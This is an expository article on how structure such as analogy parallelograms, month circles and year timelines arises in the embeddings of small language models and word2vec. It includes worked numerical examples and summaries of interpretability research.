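# Structure in the learned embeddings of small language models: how it arises, how it is found and what it shows

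## What embeddings, small language models and structure are

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a language model uses to represent a word, a piece of a word or a named thing such as a city. Models learn these numbers from text, and nobody specifies what any of them should mean, yet the arrangement of the vectors often reflects something outside the text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that the vectors for the twelve months form a closed loop in calendar order, those for historical years lie along a curve, and a linear formula can recover latitude and longitude from the vectors for places. These patterns appear in large language models and also in some of the simplest models that learn from text. Much of the research on them therefore uses small models, where it is easier to find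 out how a pattern arises and whether it affects what the model does.

### From text to vectors

A language model first cuts text into tokens, the units of its fixed vocabulary. A token may be a character, a word or a fragment of a word. The models in *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (2026) use 1,758 single characters, and those in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) use about 50,000 whole words. Most larger models use fragments, which complicates the study of named things because one name can span several tokens. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) fed the names of places and historical figures to the open model Pythia, and 97% of the names took up more than one token, with a median of three.

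Each token's vector is a row in the embedding table. The table can be large. The baseline model in *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) has 65,536 tokens and 1,024 numbers per row, so its table holds 67,108,864 parameters (numbers that training adjusts), about an eighth of the model's total.

Word2vec and GloVe, two word-embedding methods from 2013 and 2014, produce only an embedding table, which gives each word one static embedding, a vector that stays the same in every sentence. Both learn only from co-occurrence, or how often two words appear near each other. The resulting geometry closely follows pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than chance would predict.

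A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, uses the row only as a starting point. It passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector they received. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the result as a running sum:

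hidden state at layer ℓ = embedding from the table + all attention and MLP outputs from layers 1 to ℓ

The hidden state, which many papers call the residual stream, is the transformer's vector for a token at a given layer, computed using the context. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the layers and the embedding table together.

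Barenholtz illustrates the limits of a static embedding with the word "sharp", which has different senses in "sharp pain" and "sharp suit". Word2vec or GloVe gives it the same vector in both phrases, so it is no nearer to "ache" in the first than in the second. A hidden state can separate the two senses, but only once the model has the relevant context. In a transformer that processes text from left to right, the hidden state at "sharp" cannot differ between these two phrases because the noun comes later, but it can differ between "the pain was sharp" and "the suit was sharp".

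When a name spans several tokens, researchers commonly use the hidden state at the last token. Before any attention, that vector is only the embedding of the last token, so later layers have to combine information from all the tokens to represent the person or place. Barenholtz used static embeddings and instead averaged the vectors of the words in the name.

### How small is small

Some of the models in this research are tiny. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with between 15,424 and about 138,000 parameters only on strings of brackets. Transformers trained from scratch on ordinary text start at a few hundred thousand parameters. For example, *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) includes one with 0.4 million parameters and one with 18.9 million.

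Until fairly recently, it was unclear whether models of this size could handle language at all. Models of around 125 million parameters, trained on broad collections of text, rarely produced more than a few coherent words. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) suspected that the breadth of the training text was the cause. They had larger models write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands, and trained models of 1 to 33 million parameters on those stories. Models below 10 million parameters, and others with a single transformer layer, then wrote consistent stories several paragraphs long with almost perfect grammar.

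Some larger models are general-purpose, and anyone can download their parameters. The Pythia family starts at 70 million parameters and includes models with 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion and more. Google's Gemma 2B has roughly two billion. About three billion is a reasonable, though arbitrary, upper limit for "small".

Word2vec and GloVe are hard to place on this scale. The versions that Barenholtz used have 300 numbers per word. The GloVe version was trained on 6 billion tokens of text and covers 400,000 words, so it stores 120 million numbers. The word2vec version was trained on about 100 billion tokens and covers 3 million words and phrases, so it stores 900 million. Both totals are larger than those of many of the transformers above. Word2vec and GloVe still count as small because they have no layers and do no computation beyond looking up a row.

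Two transformers with the same number of parameters can differ a good deal in how much they can compute, because the embedding table can hold a large share of the parameters. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how models represent numbers, the table accounts for 131 million of a transformer's 320 million parameters. The models in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* have about 67 million parameters, about 38 million of them in a table of 50,002 rows by 768 columns.

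Small models are practical to study because researchers can retrain them. Eldan and Li typically needed less than a day on a single graphics processor to train one. *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* draws its baseline statistics from a grid of 36 training runs, which helps to separate a regular effect from an accident of one run. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* identifies the training sentences that seem to support a grammatical pattern, then removes them and retrains the model to test directly whether they mattered. Karkada and colleagues did something similar with word vectors. They deleted every sentence in which two months co-occur, and the loop of months survived at moderate vector lengths. In a model with two layers and one attention head per layer, researchers can also examine every attention pattern.

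It is less certain what such work shows about larger systems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws a comparison with biology, where researchers share fruit flies and mice as model organisms. The ideal model organism for interpretability would be open, cheap, trained by a repeatable process on public data, available in several versions with different random starting points, and representative of a broad range of systems. Most models used so far meet only some of these criteria. A toy transformer can easily meet all of them except being representative.

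### Describing an arrangement of vectors

We can introduce the usual measurements with four invented embeddings of two numbers each: January (3, 0), April (0, 1), July (−3, 0) and October (0, −1).

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For January and July it is 3 × (−3) + 0 × 0 = −9. The inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length, so January has length 3 and April has length 1. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The cosine similarity of January and April is 0, and that of January and July is −1.

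The Gram matrix is the table of all the inner products:

| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| April | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| July | −9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| October | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

This table determines every distance and angle between the vectors. For example, the squared distance between January and July is 9 + 9 − 2 × (−9) = 36, so they are 6 apart. Rotating all four vectors together changes their coordinates but not the table. Comparing Gram matrices is therefore useful because it ignores the individual coordinates of an embedding, which usually have no meaning of their own.

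Principal components are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, in order of variance, after subtracting the average vector (zero here). In the example, the first component runs horizontally and separates winter from summer. Its variance is (9 + 0 + 9 + 0)/4 = 4.5, which is 90% of the total. The second runs vertically, separates spring from autumn and has a variance of 0.5. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and researchers often start by plotting the first two or three principal components.

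In this research, structure means that relations among the vectors correspond to relations among the things they stand for. To test for it, Karkada and colleagues assign each word a position that doesn't come from the text, such as 4 for April, or latitude 48.86 and longitude 2.35 for Paris. They can then check whether the geometry of the vectors depends on the intervals between those positions.

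In the invented example, the angles between the months' vectors match the calendar, since a quarter of a year is always 90 degrees and half a year is always 180, but the distances do not. April and October are half a year apart but only 2 units from each other, while January and April are a quarter of a year apart and about 3.2 units from each other. Anyone who claims to have found structure therefore has to state which relation among the vectors matches which relation in the world.

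Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about structure is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place within it, the definition of the property and the set of test items. Their example is the well-known finding that the step from "man" to "woman" roughly equals the step from "king" to "queen". GloVe reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test of this kind and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

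### Decodable, dominant and used

Papers in this field often move between three different claims about a property such as latitude.

The weakest is that the property is decodable. A researcher trains a probe, a simple and usually linear model, to predict the property from some of the vectors and then tests it on others. The usual score for a numerical property is R², the share of the variance that the predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and a negative score is worse. A good score may partly reflect what the probe can learn by itself, so careful researchers also train it on random labels.

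A property is dominant if it organises the main directions of the space, but it can be decodable without being dominant. In the invented example, a probe could tell April from October perfectly using a direction that accounts for only a tenth of the variance.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) found the same gap in trained models. Park gave 5,075 real cities random identification numbers and trained six-layer transformers on geometric questions about them, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The models never received coordinates. A linear probe could still recover the map from most models trained on a single task, but their principal components looked very different from one task to another. They formed thread-like shapes for the distance task, scattered clusters for compass directions, and a diffuse cloud for whether one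 city lies inside a polygon of others. The principal components displayed the world map only in a model trained on all seven tasks. Park writes that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for".

The strongest claim is that the model uses the property. Harding's 2023 criterion, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), requires the system to use the information its activations carry about the property to perform the task. A probe cannot establish this because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a hidden state may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. The usual test is an intervention, in which a researcher changes the internal vectors and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Stricter definitions of a "world model", an internal representation that mirrors what the data describe, also require the model to use that representation.

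A model can also use a direction that has little of the variance. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) located a direction for birth year in Llama-2-7B, a model of seven billion parameters from Meta. When they replaced one person's value along this direction with a second person's, the model's predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's, and the mean squared error relative to that decade fell from 13.7 to 7.1. The variance along this direction was 3.83, compared with 25,570 along the first principal component.

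The bracket models are a hard case, in which a property is decodable but apparently not much more than that. The largest base model of Sharma and colleagues has 135,424 parameters and vectors of 64 numbers. It learned to continue strings with twenty kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The depth at any point in such a string is the number of brackets still open, so for ([{}]) it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. We might expect a model that closes brackets correctly to track the depth.

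A linear probe decoded depth from the final hidden states with an R² of 0.44. R² dropped to 0.08 when the probe could use only the first ten principal components, so depth is hardly a main feature of the space. Removing the decoded direction had little effect on performance. In four variants trained on harder bracket strings, depth was easier to decode (R² from 0.71 to 0.89), but removing it did not lower accuracy at all. These models depend on a lookup. At a closing bracket, attention goes almost entirely to the most recent bracket still open. Blocking that link cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link.

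However, Sharma and colleagues also removed directions found by their probes from the vectors that attention compares when it selects a token, and attention to the correct bracket collapsed. They infer that the lookup probably does draw on some of the decoded geometry. Timing may also matter, because the probe takes its hidden states from the final layer, after the lookup has happened. More generally, Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged performance after a removal does not prove that the information was unused, because the model may hold a second copy or reach the same answer in another way.

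A model can use a property without using the directions from which that property is easiest to decode. Emneby and colleagues studied a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible prediction of the next symbol depends on how probable each of the three states is, given the sequence so far. An ordinary linear probe recovered these probabilities almost perfectly, but 91.5% of its squared weight lay on a single direction along which the transformer's hidden states barely vary, and shifting them along the probe's directions barely changed the output. A second probe, with a penalty on large weights, had an error about forty times higher, but shifting the hidden states along its directions changed the output mostly as predicted, which indicates that the transformer does use the probabilities.

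## How word co-occurrence becomes distance and direction

Researchers understand the origin of such geometry best in word2vec. It learns only from which words appear near each other, so any structure in its vectors must come from the co-occurrence counts and how training compresses them.

The idea that such counts carry meaning is much older than these models. In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris argued that the contexts in which words appear reveal the semantic structure of a language, which researchers now call the distributional hypothesis. J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". On this view "doctor" and "nurse" are alike because both appear near "hospital" and "patient", whether or not they appear near each other.

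### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts are a poor measure of company, because "the" appears near almost everything. PMI corrects for this. For words i and j, the formula is

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

P(i, j) is the probability that a randomly drawn pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and P(i) is the probability of i by itself. Suppose that a text yields a million pairs of nearby words, that "the" makes up 5% of all words, and that "coffee", "cup", "glacier" and "parliament" make up 1% each. With invented counts, and natural logarithms, the calculation looks like this:

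| Pair | Expected by chance | Observed | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, cup | 100 | 800 | 8 | 2.08 |
| coffee, the | 500 | 500 | 1 | 0 |
| coffee, glacier | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| coffee, parliament | 100 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |

The case in the last row causes a practical problem. Many pairs of rare words never occur together, even in a large text, so their PMI is minus infinity.

### What word2vec optimises

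The usual version of word2vec, skip-gram with negative sampling, gives each word a word vector w, used when it is the word in focus, and a context vector c, used when it is a neighbour. For each real pair of nearby words in the text, training adds k random pairs, and the model learns to distinguish the real pairs from the random ones. It estimates the probability that a pair is real as 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c)), so training raises the inner product w·c for words that co-occur and lowers it for random pairs. Users generally discard the context vectors afterwards.

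We can work out where this process would settle. The pair (i, j) turns up as a real pair in proportion to P(i, j), and as a random pair in proportion to k P(i) P(j). The best possible odds that it is real are therefore P(i, j) / (k P(i) P(j)). In the formula above, the inner product is the logarithm of these odds, so

w_i · c_j = PMI(i, j) − log k

*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that training word2vec amounts to factorising a large table of PMI values, or writing it as the product of two much thinner tables. Word2vec does this without ever building the PMI table.

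The equation can hold exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions, and in practice they never do. With 10,000 words and two 200-number vectors per word, the model has four million numbers to reproduce a PMI table of 100 million entries. It can therefore only approximate the table, and the equation doesn't specify which approximation it learns.

Levy and Goldberg approximated a version of the PMI table by minimizing the total squared error, the natural first choice. Their vectors did at least as well as word2vec's on tests of word similarity but worse on analogies. They suspected that word2vec did better on analogies because it gives some word pairs more weight than others.

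### Which approximation training finds

A year before their paper on the months, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this problem for a close relative of word2vec. Their answer depends on a different table:

M*(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)) / ½ (P(i, j) + P(i) P(j))

M* is the excess of observed over chance co-occurrence, divided by the average of the two. For the four pairs above, it equals 1.56, 0, −1.64 and −2. M* and PMI are nearly equal when co-occurrence is close to chance. For example, when observed co-occurrence is twice chance, M* is 0.67 and PMI is 0.69. But M* stays between −2 and 2, so a pair that never co-occurs can't dominate the fit the way it does when one approximates PMI by least squares.

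Karkada and colleagues derived M* by simplifying word2vec. They replaced the logarithms in its training objective with a polynomial that matches them when the inner products are small. They reweighted the word pairs so that errors on all of them count equally, and gave each word a single vector instead of two. These changes reduce the training objective to the squared difference between M* and the Gram matrix of the embeddings, apart from constants.

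In *Analogies Explained*, Allen and Hospedales (2019) objected to using one vector per word because a Gram matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues, whereas the PMI table of a typical text does. This matters little in practice because an embedding with 200 dimensions uses only the 200 largest eigenvalues, and Karkada and colleagues found that 4,795 of the 10,000 eigenvalues of M* were not negative.

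An eigenvector of M* gives every word a score, and its eigenvalue measures how much that pattern of scores contributes to the table. If v_k(i) is the score of word i in pattern k and λ_k is the eigenvalue, then M*(i, j) is the sum of λ_k v_k(i) v_k(j) over all patterns. The best embedding with d dimensions keeps the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues, and the coordinates of word i are

√λ_1 v_1(i), √λ_2 v_2(i), …, √λ_d v_d(i)

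up to a rotation of the whole set. The square roots are there because an inner product multiplies two such coordinates, which restores the full λ_k.

The order of learning follows from two more assumptions. The vectors have to start very small, and training has to proceed in tiny steps on the statistics of the whole text instead of on random batches. The model then learns the patterns one at a time, in order of eigenvalue, starting with the largest. Each pattern stays near its initial size for a while and then grows along an S-shaped curve, at around the time

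t_k = (1/λ_k) ln(λ_k / s²)

where s² is the initial squared size. If s² is 0.0001, a pattern with eigenvalue 10 arrives at time 1.15 and one with eigenvalue 1 at time 9.2. Each arrival adds a dimension to the embedding, so stopping early has much the same effect as choosing shorter vectors. For a random start the derivation is not quite a proof, because it discards terms that become small, and Karkada and colleagues only conjecture that someone could make this step rigorous.

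They tested the theory on two billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word. The scores below are for a standard set of analogy questions. "Positive PMI" means that all negative entries become zero.

| Source of the vectors | Analogies solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified word2vec | 65.1% |
| Direct factorisation of M* | 66.3% |
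| Direct factorisation of positive PMI | 50.6% |
| Direct factorisation of PMI | 8.4% |

Counting words and computing eigenvectors therefore does nearly as well as training, and it took about ten minutes on an ordinary graphics card. The principal components are also similar. In both versions of word2vec, the words closest to the first component are common personal names, those closest to the second concern government, and those closest to the third concern geography. A component for warfare comes tenth or eleventh, and by the hundredth there is no obvious theme.

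When Karkada and colleagues made the changes separately, the polynomial barely altered the course of learning, and the equal weighting separated the steps cleanly. They did not include GloVe in the comparison. Ordinary word2vec mixes the patterns somewhat as it learns them, and the result has no known formula for arbitrary weights.

Training a transformer involves more than the statistics of word pairs. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to next-token prediction, using a simplified model. Concepts again emerge as principal components of the statistics of the training data, but the model's exact learning curves depend on a squared-error objective that language models don't normally use.

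### Why analogies form parallelograms

In the analogy mentioned earlier, king − man + woman lands near queen, so the four words' vectors roughly form a parallelogram, although the training objective doesn't explicitly require this.

Most explanations begin with ratios of probabilities, and Lee (2015) gives the intuition in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*. "Sleep" and "food" are about as likely to appear near "man" as near "woman", and near "king" as near "queen", so both ratios are close to 1. For "he", "she" or "dress", the ratios differ from 1 but are similar for both pairs. The logarithm of such a ratio is the difference between two PMI values, so if the two pairs have the same ratio for every context word, the rows of the PMI table satisfy king − queen = man − woman exactly.

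This does not explain why the ratios should match in real text, or why the parallelogram should remain when training compresses each row from 10,000 numbers to a few hundred.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved that matching ratios and exact parallelograms imply each other if word2vec reproduces the PMI table without error. They also found a condition that involves only the four words. They define

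csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y)

and show that the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as csPMI rises. Opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths, so "king" and "queen" must have the same csPMI as "man" and "woman", and "king" and "man" the same as "queen" and "woman". The four points must also lie in one plane, because a bent quadrilateral can have equal opposite sides too.

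This proof needs strong assumptions. The vectors must reproduce the table perfectly, the word vectors and context vectors must have the same geometry up to scale, and every word must be equally likely to occur in its own context. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that small errors matter little for pairs of words that often co-occur. In their tests, word2vec solved 95.4% of the analogies about the capitals of common countries, where the two words of a pair co-occur a median of 3,436.5 times on Wikipedia. It solved 9.2% of those about currencies, where the median is 19. Across 14 kinds of analogy, accuracy tended to be lower where csPMI varied more from pair to pair (correlation −0.70). This result supports the condition but does not explain why language should satisfy it.

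Allen and Hospedales base their explanation on paraphrase. They count one set of words as a paraphrase of another if the same words tend to appear around both. The analogy holds if the surroundings of "queen" and "man", when these occur together, resemble the surroundings of "king" and "woman" when these occur together. It follows that

queen = king − man + woman + paraphrase error + dependence error

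The dependence error comes from statistical links between the words within each set, and it largely cancels if the links are similar in both sets. The constant log k also cancels.

Here the vectors need not reproduce the PMI table perfectly, but compressing the table must roughly preserve sums of its rows. Least squares does this, and Allen and Hospedales assume that word2vec does too. They also assume a text large enough for every small set of words to occur together somewhere. Ethayarajh and colleagues complain that this account lacks systematic evidence that it holds in practice. The account's main illustration is a single worked example, in which the total error is smallest for "queen". It also assumes that the surroundings match, so the question about real text remains.

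*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason for the match. It treats a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, and assumes that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. An example with invented numbers shows how the parallelogram follows from this assumption.

Suppose that two words co-occur 1.8 times as often as chance if they agree on royalty, and 0.2 times as often if they differ. For gender, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8. Because the attributes are independent, the factors multiply. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and differ on gender, so they co-occur 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44 times as often as chance. "King" and "woman" differ on both, so they co-occur 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 times as often.

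Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Write r = +1 for a royal word and −1 for any other, and g = +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. Then for any two words i and j,

PMI(i, j) = −0.53 + 1.10 r_i r_j + 0.20 g_i g_j

For "king" and "queen" this gives −0.53 + 1.10 − 0.20 = 0.37, which is the logarithm of 1.44 apart from rounding. The constant is the same for all pairs and can be set aside. What is left is an inner product, if each word has the coordinates (√1.10 r, √0.20 g):

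| | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| king | 1.05 | −0.45 |
| queen | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| man | −1.05 | −0.45 |
| woman | −1.05 | 0.45 |

King − man + woman is (1.05, 0.45), which is exactly queen. The same argument works for any number of attributes of any strength, even when one value of an attribute is rarer than the other. Stronger attributes have larger eigenvalues, so by the previous section's argument the model should learn royalty before gender in this example.

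The logarithm is essential because the factors in the table of plain ratios still multiply, which creates additional patterns for combinations of attributes. These patterns distort the parallelogram once the embedding has enough dimensions to include them. In tests on Wikipedia, Korchinski and colleagues solved more analogies with the logarithmic table than with the plain one.

This explanation does not need a word for every combination of attributes. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words and added noise to the counts, and the analogies still worked well once the vectors had at least 12 dimensions. The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because a word such as "bank" has several meanings with different attributes, and some attributes apply only to certain kinds of things. Even so, this is the only one of these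 accounts that derives the matching ratios from a simple claim about words.

### Why analogies survive the deletion of their word pairs

The step from "king" to "queen" does not seem to depend on sentences that mention both words. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues removed the co-occurrences of the word pairs that exemplify a relation, and the analogies still held. The loop of months described earlier also remained after a similar deletion.

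The attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues accounts for this. Ten attributes give 1,024 possible words and a PMI table with about a million entries. Each word has one partner that differs from it only in gender. Deleting all these pairs changes 1,024 entries, or 0.1% of the table. The evidence about gender is spread over the other entries, including those for "king" with "actress" and "queen" with "he".

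The effect on the geometry is correspondingly small. An attribute's eigenvalue is on the order of the number of words, here about 1,000, while the deletion can shift it by an amount on the order of its square root, about 32. The gap widens as the number of attributes grows. As long as the eigenvalues are well separated, the eigenvectors and the word vectors hardly move.

Korchinski and colleagues also checked this on Wikipedia. They blanked out the entries for all pairs in a given family of analogies, and accuracy fell only minimally. The deletion adds some noisy patterns, which spoil the analogies when the vectors have very many dimensions.

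### What the analogy test measures

Much of the evidence above is open to a serious objection. The standard test computes king − man + woman and finds the nearest word, but excludes "king", "man" and "woman" as answers. When Linzen (2016) removed this restriction for word2vec in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was the one in the position of "king" in 93% of cases and the one in the position of "woman" in another 5%.

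With the restriction in place, the right answer may just be the starting word's nearest neighbour. For plurals, Linzen got 70% right by ignoring the example pair and choosing the nearest neighbour of the singular. Subtracting the step instead of adding it still gave the right answer 45% of the time.

Linzen compared the full method with two shortcuts on all 14 kinds of analogy, using vectors trained with different context windows. The shortcut scores are approximate because they are calculated from the differences Linzen reports.

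| Words on each side | Full method | Nearest to "king" | Nearest to "king" + "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 60% | 24% | 31% |
| 10 | 58% | 25% | 32% |

With the wider windows, about half of the score can be reached without subtracting anything. The narrow window gives the lowest total score but the best evidence for consistent steps. The average score for a set of vectors can therefore be quite misleading about their geometry.

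Reversing the questions lowered accuracy on American cities and states from 69% to 17%. If the test measures only steps, reversal should make no difference, because the step is the same in both directions. Accuracy may have dropped because many cities share a state and cannot all be the same step away from it. But countries and capitals match one to one, and accuracy on the common ones still fell from 90% to 53%.

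Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) reached similar conclusions in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, using a harder set of 98,000 questions covering 40 relations. With published GloVe and word2vec vectors, accuracy fell as the answer got further from the starting word. For nearly 40% of the questions the method solved with GloVe, the answer was among the starting word's ten nearest neighbours. Accuracy was 59% for inflections such as "follow" and "follows", 26% for encyclopaedic facts and 8% for derived words such as "home" and "homeless". A 2025 survey, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, still lists the dependence on nearby words among the method's known problems.

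The exclusion rule can also lower the vectors' score. If the question is "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the rule forbids the correct answer, "white". Rogers and colleagues also cite work in which a trained classifier recovered relations that the arithmetic had missed, so a low score does not mean that the information is absent.

Analogies can fail without the exclusion rule even when their two steps are far more similar than chance would produce. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) traces the failures to steps that are not similar enough for the arithmetic to work. If all vectors have length 1 and the two steps are equally long, "queen" beats "king" only if the angle between the steps is below 60 degrees, which means a cosine similarity above 0.5. Steps with a similarity of 0.4 would therefore fail almost every time, although two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have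 a cosine similarity within about 0.06 of zero.

Karkada and colleagues took about 30 word pairs for a relation, such as the past tense and participle of a verb, and computed the Gram matrix of their difference vectors. Its eigenvalues looked like those of random noise, except for one much larger value that mostly reflected the average difference vector. The other relations in the standard test gave the same result. The word pairs in a relation therefore share a direction, but their difference vectors also vary a lot.

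Adding dimensions first strengthens the shared direction relative to the noise and later weakens it. In large embeddings, the computed point is much less aligned with the right answer, but accuracy often stays high because the competing words have also moved away from that point.

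## Why circles, timelines, maps and trees appear in embeddings

Months, years and places differ by degree, unlike attributes such as "royal" and "female", which are either present or absent. March is nearer to April than to August. In the 2026 paper on the loop of months, Karkada and colleagues explain the geometry of such words with one assumption about text: how often two words co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them in time or space. January and February should then co-occur about as often, relative to chance, as November and December. This property is called translation symmetry because moving both words along the calendar by the same amount does not change the statistics.

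The geometry arises because word2vec-like models learn the leading eigenvectors of M*, the table of excess co-occurrence. If the entries of M* depend only on distance, its eigenvectors are waves.

### Four seasons on a circle

An invented example with four words shows how this works. Suppose that M* is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
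|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

A pattern of scores is an eigenvector if multiplying the table by it returns the same pattern at a different size. Take the scores 1, 0, −1 and 0. The winter row gives 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.9, the summer row gives −0.9, and the other two give 0. The pattern comes back at 0.9 times its size, so its eigenvalue is 0.9. The table has four such patterns:

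| Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.1 |

The first pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so it disappears when we subtract the average vector to find the principal components. The second and third patterns are a cosine and a sine with one cycle per year. Scaling each to length 1 and multiplying by √0.9 places the seasons on a circle in calendar order, with winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67).

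The circle is round because the second and third patterns have equal eigenvalues. They must be equal because moving the calendar on by one season turns the second pattern into the third but leaves the table unchanged. Statistics with this symmetry could not produce the months invented at the start, where January is three times as far from the centre as April.

The fourth pattern has two cycles per year. It raises winter and summer by 0.16 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. The real month embeddings form a similar saddle in three dimensions, which researchers often compare to a Pringle crisp.

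### How large each wave is

With twelve months there are waves of one to six cycles per year. Number the months m = 0 to 11. For n from 1 to 5, the wave with n cycles places month m at

√(2λ_n / 12) × (cos(2πnm/12), sin(2πnm/12))

so each wave forms its own circle, and the full embedding combines them. The sixth wave only alternates between two values. The eigenvalue λ_n comes from the kernel, the curve that gives M* as a function of distance, and measures how strongly a wave with n cycles contributes to that curve.

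On Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the kernel is close to exponential. They rescale positions so that the whole year, or the whole period, runs from −1 to 1, and write

C(Δx) = exp(−|Δx| / σ)

where Δx is the distance between two words and σ sets how quickly co-occurrence falls off. For a loop they also add the longer routes round it, since a mention of April may sit near the following January as well as the previous one. With many evenly spaced words, the size of wave n is then proportional to

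a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²)), with k_n = πn

If σ is 0.5, the kernel along the shortest route falls by a factor of about 2.7 every three months, and the first three values are 0.54, 0.30 and 0.21. Slow waves always come first, so a plot of the top two principal components shows a plain circle, and the faster waves appear only in later dimensions.

The kernel fits the month statistics well except on the diagonal, which pairs each month with itself. This error has little effect, because adding the same amount to every diagonal entry raises all the eigenvalues equally and doesn't change the patterns. The theory predicts the waves' frequencies and relative sizes, but it usually gets their overall size wrong because it assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, which isn't true for real text. When Karkada and colleagues treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates also followed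 the predicted curves.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the analysis on a much smaller text, 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. The average for each interval accounted for 87% of the variance in M* among pairs of months, so the symmetry is approximate but strong. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the first circle, against a prediction of 30, and 66 degrees apart on the second, against a prediction of 60. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month names were shuffled.

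Both studies treat "May" differently from the other months because the word is usually a verb in English, as in "it may rain", and a static embedding blends the verb with the month. Karkada and colleagues left May out when they computed the principal components of their Wikipedia embeddings, while Storan and colleagues separated the two senses in the text beforehand. Leaving May out is reasonable because the theory concerns words whose position in the year is their main distinguishing feature.

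### Timelines and maps

Historical years do not wrap round, and the two ends change the waves. The eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, apart from a constant, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. For the first, third and later odd-numbered components, the frequency has to satisfy

k_n = (n + 1)π/2 − arctan(σk_n)

A similar equation applies to the even-numbered components, and the formula for a_n is the same. With σ = 0.5, the first three components complete about 0.73, 1.11 and 1.62 cycles over the whole period.

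The first component thus rises through most of the period and turns back slightly near the ends. The second has one value in the middle and the opposite value towards both ends. Plotted together, the two components form an open, horseshoe-like curve, and further components add the ripples seen in three-dimensional plots of years and numbers. Karkada and colleagues confirmed these shapes for the years 1700 to 2020. The measured curves also have kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the war years that these years co-occur differently from other years the same distance apart, which weakly breaks the symmetry.

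Methods such as principal component analysis can produce wave shapes from many kinds of data, so the agreement on several frequencies and relative sizes is better evidence for the theory than the horseshoe itself.

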